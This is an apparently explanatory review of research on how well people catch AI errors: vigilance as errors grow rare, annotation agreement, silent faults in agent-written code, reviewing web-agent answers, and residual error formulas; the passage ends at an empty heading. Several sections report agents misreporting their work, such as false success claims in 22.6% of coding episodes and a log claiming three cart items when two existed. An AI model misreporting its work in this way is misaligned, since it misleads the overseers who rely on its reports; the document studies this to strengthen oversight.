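Feedback seems to determine whether people become stricter or more lenient as targets become rare. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues found that people widened a category as its members became rare if they received no feedback, and narrowed it if they did. Caruso and colleagues suggest that after a long run of "no" answers, people without feedback start to doubt their idea of what they are looking for. When people search for a definite object, though, withholding feedback has usually removed the shift toward strictness without reliably making them more lenient.

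The kind of category probably matters too, because "unethical" and "blue" have blurry boundaries, whereas the presence of a tool in a bag is clear-cut. If so, annotators who label rude chatbot replies may start to flag merely brusque ones as the chatbot becomes more polite, and their labels will then understate how much it has improved. A reviewer checking for wrong drug doses, by contrast, would be more likely to let errors through. The results with research proposals give the first prediction some support, but the second is an inference from results with images.

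### As AI errors become rarer

Several recent experiments controlled how often an AI was wrong, but errors were never rare enough to test the low-prevalence effect properly. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. This made no difference to how well people checked the next seven, so three items do not seem enough to shift a reviewer's threshold. But four of those seven figures were wrong, a far higher rate than in Wolfe's baggage task.

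In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI that got 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams wrong. People who saw more errors were less willing to use the AI, but the study did not measure how many errors they caught. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI lie detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Each participant judged ten statements, so the more accurate version would have made about one mistake per person.

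The claim that reviewers of AI-written text and code miss more errors as models improve is therefore still an inference. Two findings support it: Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between searches of baggage, medical images, everyday objects and letters, and the effect seems to come from expectations, which a reader of code also has. But reviewers of AI output often never learn whether they were right, and the effect is weaker without feedback. They can also run tests, and an error in a report may take any form, whereas Wolfe's volunteers knew they were looking for tools. A moderate effect seems likely, but the figures from baggage searches are a poor guide to its size.

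When a model makes fewer errors, fewer can get through review even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose Wolfe's figures did apply to AI outputs. If a model got 500 of 1,000 outputs wrong and reviewers missed 7% of the errors, 35 would get through. If a better model got ten wrong and reviewers missed 30%, three would get through.

An increase in the number of outputs can undo that gain. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the chance that an output contains an error and d the chance that a reviewer detects it. In the example above, the total would return to 35 if the better model led people to produce about 12 times as many outputs. Naito also assumes that reviewers check less when errors are rare, but does not test this.

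*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible reviewer should keep checking a draft before stopping (the quitting threshold). In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that slips through takes ten hours. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes and will miss 8.5% of the errors. At 2%, the best time is about four minutes, and the reviewer misses 42%. Below 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. Between 10% and 0.85%, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%, because the reviewer checks less as the AI improves, and the extra missed errors cancel out the improvement.

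In the model, reviewers know the true error rate. Real reviewers have to estimate it, partly from the errors they catch, so a reviewer who misses 30% of errors will think the AI is better than it is. Lijo tested the effect of underestimating the error rate on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. With the correct rate, it let none through.

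People may also lose the motivation to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an economic model in which the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then sensibly drop human review and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. But to drop review safely, it would need to know that errors are rare. In Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. If checkers miss rare errors, 352 apparently clean drafts would not be enough to show this.

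## Can people apply written labelling rules consistently?

Careful people can agree almost perfectly when applying one written rule and no better than chance when applying another. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found both results among the same three researchers, all doctoral students. The paper used one category from each of 14 published political science studies that sort texts into categories, and 100 texts drawn at random. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message criticises an opponent. The three researchers labelled the texts separately and did not discuss hard cases. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts, and 165 crowd workers labelled a smaller selection. Everyone used the same codebooks, most of which had a definition of about ten words and equally short rules for Yes, No and borderline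 cases.

Agreement among the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.87 to −0.02. These are nine of the 14 tasks:

| What the students looked for | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of an opponent in campaign messages | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes as a cost of climate action | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88% |
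| Moral rhetoric in party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate change as a security issue | 0.43 | 87% |
| Commercial issues in diplomats' interviews | 0.37 | 90% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric in parliament | −0.02 | 53% |

Some of the low alphas are partly due to rare labels. For example, the students agreed on 90% of the diplomats' interviews, but few of those texts concerned commerce. When a label is this rare and there are only 100 texts, changing a single label can change alpha a lot.

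The same explanation does not work for emotive rhetoric, because 53% is about what coin tosses would produce. Under the rule, annotators had to look for emotionally charged words that evoke feelings. In one of the disputed speeches, a member of parliament praised a colleague's "distinguished record" and told her constituents to be proud of her. The codebook does not cover routine parliamentary courtesy, so each student had to decide alone whether it counted as emotion.

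### The same texts divide everyone

The texts that divided the students also divided the language models, which suggests that the students were not merely careless. Careless disagreements should have fallen more or less at random. The researchers sorted the texts by whether two of the students agreed, then compared each model's label with the third student's. In the seven tasks with the higher alphas, the models matched the third student on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they split. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

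Overall, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. In the tasks with higher alphas, alpha averaged 0.61 among students and between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest. In the other tasks, it averaged 0.28 among students and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models.

Expertise did not make people more consistent on the hard cases either. Five specialists with doctorates each labelled 20 texts, on either climate security or fiscal policy. Like pairs of students, pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the ten texts in each task that the models agreed on most, and 60% of the time on the ten most contested texts.

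Crowd workers were less consistent. Each labelled 20 texts from one task, half of them easy and half contested by the same measure. Their average alpha with the students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models scored higher in 11 of the 14 tasks. Like the other groups, the workers disagreed more about the contested texts, but pairs of workers also gave different labels about a quarter of the time on the easy ones. Ambiguity can't explain much of the disagreement on the easy texts, because the students and models had little trouble with them. No trait the researchers measured reliably explained which workers did well.

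Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and a model disagree, the model should not automatically be counted as wrong, and that quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive people to models. The first conclusion is well supported. Agreement scores can't establish the second, because people and models may misread in the same way. GPT-5.5 also drafted parts of the codebooks and then used them to label texts. The researchers checked the drafts against the original articles, but the wording may still suit language models better than people.

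The students are also an unusual benchmark, because they were the study's own authors and worked without the training, trial round and chance to reconcile interpretations that are normal in this kind of research. A trained team would probably have agreed more. Longer codebooks might also have helped, so the researchers repeated the exercise on three further studies with full coding instructions available. In the two where several original coders had labelled the texts, the students' alphas were 0.51 and 0.55, compared with 0.45 and 0.56 for the original coders. Professionally written instructions therefore did not guarantee high agreement, even among the people who first used them.

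### Careless people, unclear rules and ambiguous items

Two people may label an item differently because one was careless or unskilled, because the rule was unclear, or because the item allows two readings. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue that researchers tend to blame the annotators, who visibly do the work. They imagine a team that asks annotators to find text that would "represent a good output from a chatbot", without further instructions. The labels are inconsistent, but even the best annotator could only have guessed what the team meant by "good". In a second imagined case, annotators use ChatGPT after the team has told them not to, and rewriting the task would not stop someone determined to do so.

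The causes can also combine. An annotator given the vague instruction might use ChatGPT in the honest belief that this is how to find good chatbot answers. A manager who sees only the poor labels may then try to hire better workers when the task needed rewriting.

| Cause | Typical pattern | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or unskilled annotator | One person departs from the others on easy items, or labels the same item differently the second time | Training, rest or a different annotator |
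| Unclear rule | Careful people split on the same kind of item, and each is consistent | A clearer rule or a worked example |
| Item with two readings | Careful people still split under a clear rule, and each can defend the label | More context, or a decision to accept both labels |

A project can see these patterns only if several people label the same items. Otherwise, an annotator who flags many comments as hateful might be strict or might have received a batch with more hateful comments. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes a way to separate the two. Four annotators reviewed each comment, and every batch included six comments from a shared reference set that ranged from mild to severe. These overlaps linked all the annotators into one network, so a statistical model could estimate how strict each person was separately from how hateful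 each comment was. The method can identify a consistently strict annotator, but it can't determine whether that strictness is right.

Telling an unclear rule from an ambiguous item takes another round of work. Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample, discussing disagreements and revising the codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve them. Items that careful people still label differently are probably ambiguous. To find more ambiguous items cheaply, they suggest running several language models on more texts and giving people the ones on which the models disagree.

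These texts are hard to identify from their wording. The researchers tested six features that might predict disagreement, including rare words, negation, hedging and unclear pronouns. Only length had a statistically significant link to disagreement among the students, who disagreed more often on longer texts. Ambiguity seems to depend on how a text fits a particular rule, so a speech that is hard to label for emotion might be easy to label for fiscal policy.

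### What a clearer codebook achieved

The best evidence that rules matter comes from the task on an adversary's domestic politics. Annotators read advice to American leaders during Cold War crises and decided whether each text was mainly about the opponent's politics and resolve or about military matters. After the researchers revised the codebook, alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students.

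The students, however, were labelling the same 100 texts for the second time, so familiarity may have contributed. The crowd workers provide a fairer test because the researchers randomly gave 10 of them the old codebook and 12 the new one. On the same 20 texts, alpha was 0.05 among workers with the old codebook and 0.36 among those with the new one. Their agreement with the students was only slightly higher with the new codebook (66%, compared with 60%), and that difference could be due to chance. A clearer codebook probably makes people more consistent, but how much it would help in other tasks is uncertain.

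It is also unclear which change helped. The definition and rules are almost the same in both printed codebooks, although Nakamura and colleagues describe the revision as having clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance on mixed cases. Even the revised entry on mixed texts ends with a warning that they may be hard to code. The main difference is four examples, two of political texts and two of military ones. Either the examples produced most of the improvement, or the printed original differs slightly from the version the students first used.

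### One speech under two rules

Extra precision can make a difference when, for example, an annotator has to decide whether a speech to the United Nations about the Maldives presents climate change as a security issue. The speaker described climate change as a daily reality and warned that environmental damage was threatening "the very survival of our people".

Under the short codebook, the answer is Yes if a text describes climate as a matter of security, conflict or instability, or as an issue for the UN Security Council. The excerpt mentions none of these. The answer is No if the text has no security, conflict or threat framing, but the excerpt plainly describes a threat. A third line lists "existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction" as borderline but gives no label for it, so a careful annotator could defend either answer.

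The researchers later wrote a longer codebook for this task. Under its rules, a text also counts as Yes if it presents climate change as a threat to existence that requires urgent or emergency measures. The annotator now has two narrower questions to answer. The speech clearly describes a threat to the country's existence. It also conveys some urgency, since the speaker said the change was already happening, but the excerpt doesn't call for emergency action, so a literal reader might still choose No. One of the codebook's examples supports Yes, because it is a Pacific nation's speech about rising seas that describes a similar threat and also doesn't ask for emergency measures.

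Part of this gain in consistency comes from prescribing labels for ambiguous cases. In another speech, the speaker listed challenges "from climate change to refugees to war and violence" and called for urgent action. Nakamura and colleagues consider the speech ambiguous under the original study's definition, because the speaker may have been comparing climate change to war or just listing separate problems. Their longer codebook includes the same speech as an example of Yes. Annotators who have read the example will label the speech the same way, even though the speaker's meaning is still unclear.

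Nor did the longer rules settle everything. When the researchers applied them to 200 randomly chosen passages, they still judged 24 to be ambiguous.

### The cost of precision

Each added rule gives annotators more to remember. One of the full codebooks that the students tried has 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, each with definitions, exclusions and examples. A roadside bomb that hits soldiers belongs in one category and a gun battle with soldiers in another. A fight between two crowds is normally a riot and a crowd's fight with police is normally a violent demonstration, with an exception for repeated clashes around a single event. The students' agreement with the dataset's original labels averaged an alpha of 0.46, compared with 0.64 and 0.67 for two of the strongest models. Long rules may be harder for people to keep track of than for capable models, though the students'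 lack of training could also explain the gap.

People can reread the rules instead of memorising them, but this takes time. In *Characterizing Time Spent in Video Object Tracking Annotation Tasks*, Rechkemmer, Williams and colleagues (2023) gave 40 full-time annotators an hour to mark vehicles in driving videos. Some had to mark every motor vehicle, while others first had to check several conditions, such as whether the vehicle was in the same or a neighbouring lane and whether its brake lights came on at any point in the video. Annotators with the extra conditions stepped back to earlier frames 961 times on average, compared with about 429 for the others. Across both groups, 68% kept returning to the written guidelines during the task.

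Some of that rewinding was unavoidable, because nobody can tell from one frame whether a brake light comes on later. The figures measure effort, not accuracy, so they don't show that longer rules cause more mistakes. They do show that a one-line rule may take an annotator many minutes to apply. If an employer adds conditions to the rules but keeps the same hourly quota, annotators will probably guess more.

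Mechanical rules avoid the memory problem but can measure the wrong thing. If the climate task's only rule were to answer Yes when the text contains the word "security", annotators would agree almost perfectly. But they would reject the speech about the Maldives and accept one that mentioned climate change in passing before turning to reform of the Security Council. Telling annotators to answer No whenever they are unsure also raises agreement, but it does so by hiding their doubts.

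### Layout, order and label options

The layout of the labelling screen can change the labels even when the rule stays the same. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports experiments in which annotators judged whether tweets were hateful and whether they were offensive. Their answers differed significantly depending on whether the two questions appeared on one screen or on separate screens.

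The order of the tweets also affected the labels. Annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one, which is early evidence that people judge items partly by contrast with nearby items. They also became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. Tiredness, learning or a stricter response threshold, like the one that develops during a long monitoring task, could explain this decline.

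Random ordering stops such effects from falling on the same items every time. But it conflicts with active learning, which saves money by having software choose the next item that would most improve the model. A project that uses active learning has to weigh the savings against the risk that the chosen order distorts the labels.

Designers must also decide which answers to offer. More categories capture finer distinctions but require more thought. With a "don't know" option, annotators don't have to choose a label they think is wrong, but they may use it to skip anything slightly difficult. Beck finds the evidence on whether the option helps inconclusive. An "other" category is easier to justify when the list of labels cannot cover every case, since annotators would otherwise have to mislabel some items.

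These choices can affect the AI as well as the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a screen for labelling hateful and offensive tweets, and found that the version affected the models trained on the labels. A developer who collects labels with only one version may also misjudge how well a model performs. The study could not isolate the effect of putting the hate speech button first, because none of the versions simply reversed the order of the options.

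*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that task design influenced language models' labels too. It tested seven models on 3,000 tweets with 12 defensible task designs, which differed in ways such as whether the model had to report its confidence. Fatigue and boredom therefore can't fully explain design effects, and replacing human annotators with models would not remove these effects.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

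Some researchers think projects should record disagreement instead of trying to eliminate it. *Discipline and Label* (2024) describes two approaches to task design that Röttger and Hovy identified. A project can ask, "Does this statement offend you?" and welcome different answers. Or it can try to keep personal opinion out by asking whether the statement has listed features, such as insulting language and a named social group. Röttger and Hovy argue that even the strictest checklist leaves some room for opinion.

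The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when people's values shape their judgments. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) questions whether hate speech has one universally acceptable label. It cites research by Roussos and Dovidio on hate speech against Black people, in which participants with stronger anti-Black prejudice tended to appeal to free speech and were less inclined to see a hate crime. A majority vote would hide that split, and the winning label would depend on who was in the annotator pool.

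But many tasks do have a right answer. Beck separates objective tasks, which aim to find the true label, from subjective ones, which aim to learn from the differences between people. Whether a cell is cancerous doesn't depend on how many students say it is, and a wrong dose is still wrong if two out of five reviewers miss it. If a developer treats such mistakes as legitimate perspectives, the AI may learn them.

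Individual labels are still useful in objective tasks, because a three-to-two split indicates that an item is harder than one labelled unanimously. The distinction between the two kinds of task is not always clear. Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on is among the most rule-bound annotation tasks, yet Zhu and Rzeszotarski note that researchers have found many words with more than one acceptable label. A project may therefore need to correct annotators on some items and accept more than one answer on others.

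Some users of labels need a single decision on each text, such as a platform that must remove a comment or leave it up. For estimating a total, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. They calculate the share of Yes labels twice, counting every ambiguous text first as No and then as Yes. If 30 texts out of 100 are clearly Yes and 12 are ambiguous, the true share lies between 30% and 42%. The 24 ambiguous passages among the 200 on climate change would also produce a range 12 points wide. When the researchers applied the same idea to the original study's analysis of which countries treat climate change as a security issue, they found that different defensible labels could reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

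## Can reviewers spot an output that is almost right?

An output that is almost right contains an error that a reviewer could demonstrate, unlike an ambiguous speech, which may have no single correct label. Reviewers still miss many of these errors, even when the errors are common and the reviewers are not rushed.

A short program returns the items that two lists share, in order and without repeats. A language model wrote an assertion for it, a line of code that raises an error if the program's answer breaks a rule. The assertion picks out every item in the first list that also appears in the second, then compares the result with the program's answer. This works on many lists. But if the first list contains the number 1 twice and the second list also contains it, the assertion expects two 1s and rejects a correct answer that contains only one. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion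 recognized that it was wrong, although 92% of those who saw a sound assertion for the same program recognized that it was right.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and two co-authors asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each, about half of them faulty. The programmers accepted 74% of the sound assertions but rejected only 49% of the faulty ones. If those figures came from a single reviewer, they would give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a response threshold (c) of about 0.33. The programmers leaned towards accepting assertions, but poor sensitivity was the bigger problem, because with a neutral threshold they would still have missed about 38% of the faulty ones.

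Near-correct outputs also pass the checks that people make first. They read fluently, and if they are code, they run and usually pass the available tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 code changes by AI agents. Nearly all of these changes had passed automated tests. The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. Even after allowing for this, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that code is ready to use. The estimate is not a rate of hidden errors in current code, because some objections concerned style, the agents had no chance to revise their work, and the newest model dated from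 2025.

### Silent faults in an agent's code

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it contained a silent fault, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. After one result was lost, participants had fixed 28 of the remaining 71 silent faults, or 39%.

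In one task, the agent had to work out each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member with an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 would have a total of $40 instead of zero. A reviewer who reran the supplied example might not see anything wrong. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault either, because the code was right to ignore cancellations. To find it, the reviewer had to test a refund or notice that the code never subtracted refunds.

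Nine of the 12 people who received this fault in the billing task fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a fault in a program that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class that ended at 10:00 and another that began at 10:00 became a single class. The billing task's description included refunds, which probably prompted people to test one, but they had to think of back-to-back classes themselves. Success on the other four tasks ranged from 25% to 50%. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

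Few participants relied on the automatic checks alone. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| What the participant did | Silent faults (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The most common failure was to check the output without checking anything relevant to the fault. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In five others, they had evidence of the fault in front of them but did not understand what it meant.

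After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent faults before this feedback and 51% after it. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the fault, and participants were better at recognizing it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since participants were more familiar with the tasks by then.

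A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 faults came from only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled the rate. Overall, participants did about as well on silent faults after a visible failure (40%) as on those before it (39%).

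### Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

Participants in the coding experiment rated their confidence after each task. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent faults they failed to fix. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second). Seeing their first-round results did not make them much less confident. An employer who rechecked only work that reviewers felt unsure about would therefore miss most of these errors.

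The programmers who judged assertions rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average, whether the assertion was sound or faulty and whether they had judged it correctly or not. When a comment described an assertion but left out one of its conditions, average confidence was 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% without any, although only the difference in accuracy between incomplete and exact comments was statistically significant. Even exact comments did not reliably improve accuracy over having none. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions, where longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

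Time spent was more informative. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. But the programmers who judged assertions had nothing to repair, and they also took longer when they caught an error (123 seconds) than when they accepted a faulty assertion (97 seconds).

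Much of that extra time may look like idleness. Participants who fixed a silent fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator than their confidence ratings, but only when compared with each person's usual ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point more thorough on the one they caught.

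### Answers from a web-browsing agent

A reviewer can test code by running it, but may have to retrace an agent's steps to check an answer assembled from websites. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of this work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operated a web browser and kept a log of its steps with screenshots.

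In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task asked how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct figure. In another task, a participant read in the log that three items had been added to an online food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

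The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. Still, the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page or skip part of it, and a summary of the plan can hide such mistakes.

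In the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full log, highlighted the evidence and linked each requirement to it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
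| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose by only two judgments out of 48. The detailed results imply that this gain came from people no longer rejecting correct answers, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display, they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they caught one (4.82 compared with 4.23).

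Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand based on the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a tick. The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. People with less time would probably rely on the ticks more.

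### Shortcuts in everyday work

Outside experiments, developers often check less than this. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of people who program with AI, 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Nearly all (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 53% of scientific programmers described running the code and seeing that it raised no errors, a check the billing program would also have passed. Fewer described reading the code (19%), and only 7.5% compared its output with a result they already had.

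The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 took similar shortcuts. Some skimmed the code, some relied on passing tests, and some approved the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Several who relied on test results recognized that the results were only as good as the tests.

Developers also trusted the agent in areas they did not know well, which Dhanorkar and colleagues regard as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking. A developer who did not know a software library said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

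The developers had practical reasons for working this way. Agents produce a lot of code, and people find it harder to read than code they wrote themselves. When an agent fixes one problem, it may change something elsewhere, so each fix needs another full review. Some developers checked prototypes lightly and saved their effort for important systems, where a developer still read and approved every line. The interviews cannot show how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through.

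Relying on an agent's summary is risky because agents sometimes misreport their work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had given a false account of its own work, such as whether it had succeeded. The data include only cases that developers noticed and complained about, so they leave out any false report that fooled the developer.

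### Skill, requirements and tests

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people catch silent faults. In the coding experiment, participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent faults, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the 17% is about two faults out of 12 and the 57% is about eight out of 14. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that familiarity with the tool doesn't make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

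In the study of assertions, by contrast, neither general experience nor expertise in Python predicted accuracy among the 86 programmers. This may be because they had the relevant code in front of them and only had to give a verdict, while the programmers working with the agent had to decide what to test, interpret the result and repair the code. Most of the programmers who judged assertions also had at least moderate skill in Python, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Domain skill probably matters most when the reviewer has to work out what could go wrong, but even the advanced programmers missed about four silent faults in ten.

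Reviewers also need to keep the requirements in mind and notice which ones nobody has tested. Participants in the coding experiment could reopen the task description at any time, so memory alone was seldom the problem. But some requirements are never written down. For example, the aquarium charged Washington residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

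Checking an output against each requirement works well when one is missing. In a follow-up to the assertion study, ten programmers thought aloud, and one quickly saw that an assertion didn't require all the numbers to be whole. This method is less useful when every requirement seems to be present but the logic is wrong, as in the assertion that expected two 1s. To catch that error, a reviewer has to make up a list with a repeated number and work out what happens.

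People seldom look for an example that would break an output unless they already suspect it is wrong. The ten programmers judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of the 18, they were confirming a doubt they already had. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong seven times out of 12. Reviewers therefore need to be willing to try to break an output that looks right. One participant in the coding experiment did so with a program that was supposed to treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same label. "The supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior," the participant explained, and testing that requirement exposed the fault.

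## How many AI errors remain after human review?

The residual error rate, the share of outputs that are still wrong after review, depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors reviewers miss:

residual error rate = error prevalence × miss rate

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They miss the other 40%, so 20 wrong outputs remain (5% × 40% = 2%). If a better model gets only 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, six remain (1% × 60% = 0.6%). Fewer errors remain with the better model, although reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Even without review, the better model would leave only 10 errors, half as many as the older model left with review.

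For a fixed number of outputs, more errors remain after review only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than prevalence shrinks. In this example, prevalence fell to a fifth of its earlier level, so the miss rate would have to rise from 40% to more than 200%, which is impossible. An increase is possible when reviewers start with a low miss rate. If they miss only 10% of errors and a new model halves the number of errors, more will remain once reviewers miss over 20%.

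The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and leave sound outputs alone. In practice, they sometimes change something that was right. Adding those mistakes gives:

residual error rate = (error prevalence × miss rate) + (share of sound outputs × share of those that reviewers spoil)

If reviewers introduce errors into 1% of correct outputs, they add nine or ten errors to the older model's remaining 20, for a total of about 30, still well below the original 50. With the better model, they add about ten errors to the remaining six, so review raises the total from 10 to about 16. Review would reduce the better model's errors only if reviewers introduced errors into fewer than 0.4% of its correct outputs.

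### Checking figures against a table

The miss rate varies greatly with the type of error, even when the same people do the checking. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants checked figures against tables from the company reports. Each figure was for one type of emissions in one year. The researchers wrote the figures, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already worked out the right answers.

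Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77% when the figure was in the table but belonged to a different year or type of emissions. They caught only 31% when the figure broke a rule for what counts as a valid answer, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected correct figures they did not understand. Only 21% accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry, because recognizing it as correct required knowing that there are two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity.

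If the four wrong figures among the seven that counted included one error of each type, participants missed about a third of the errors overall. The formula then gives a residual error rate of about 19% (57% × 33%), not counting any correct figures that they made wrong. People would soon stop using a tool that was wrong 57% of the time, so the 19% is a poor guide to ordinary work.

Beck and colleagues also varied the effort involved in flagging an error. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra typing seems to have made people less willing to flag figures without changing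 how well they could tell right ones from wrong ones. To avoid this, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags.

Some participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this made no detectable difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, or participants may already have been trying and found the rules hard. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably, but they also rejected more correct figures.

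Everyone in the experiment did the task with AI suggestions, so the results don't show which errors people missed because they trusted the AI and which they would have made anyway on a difficult table.

### Automation bias

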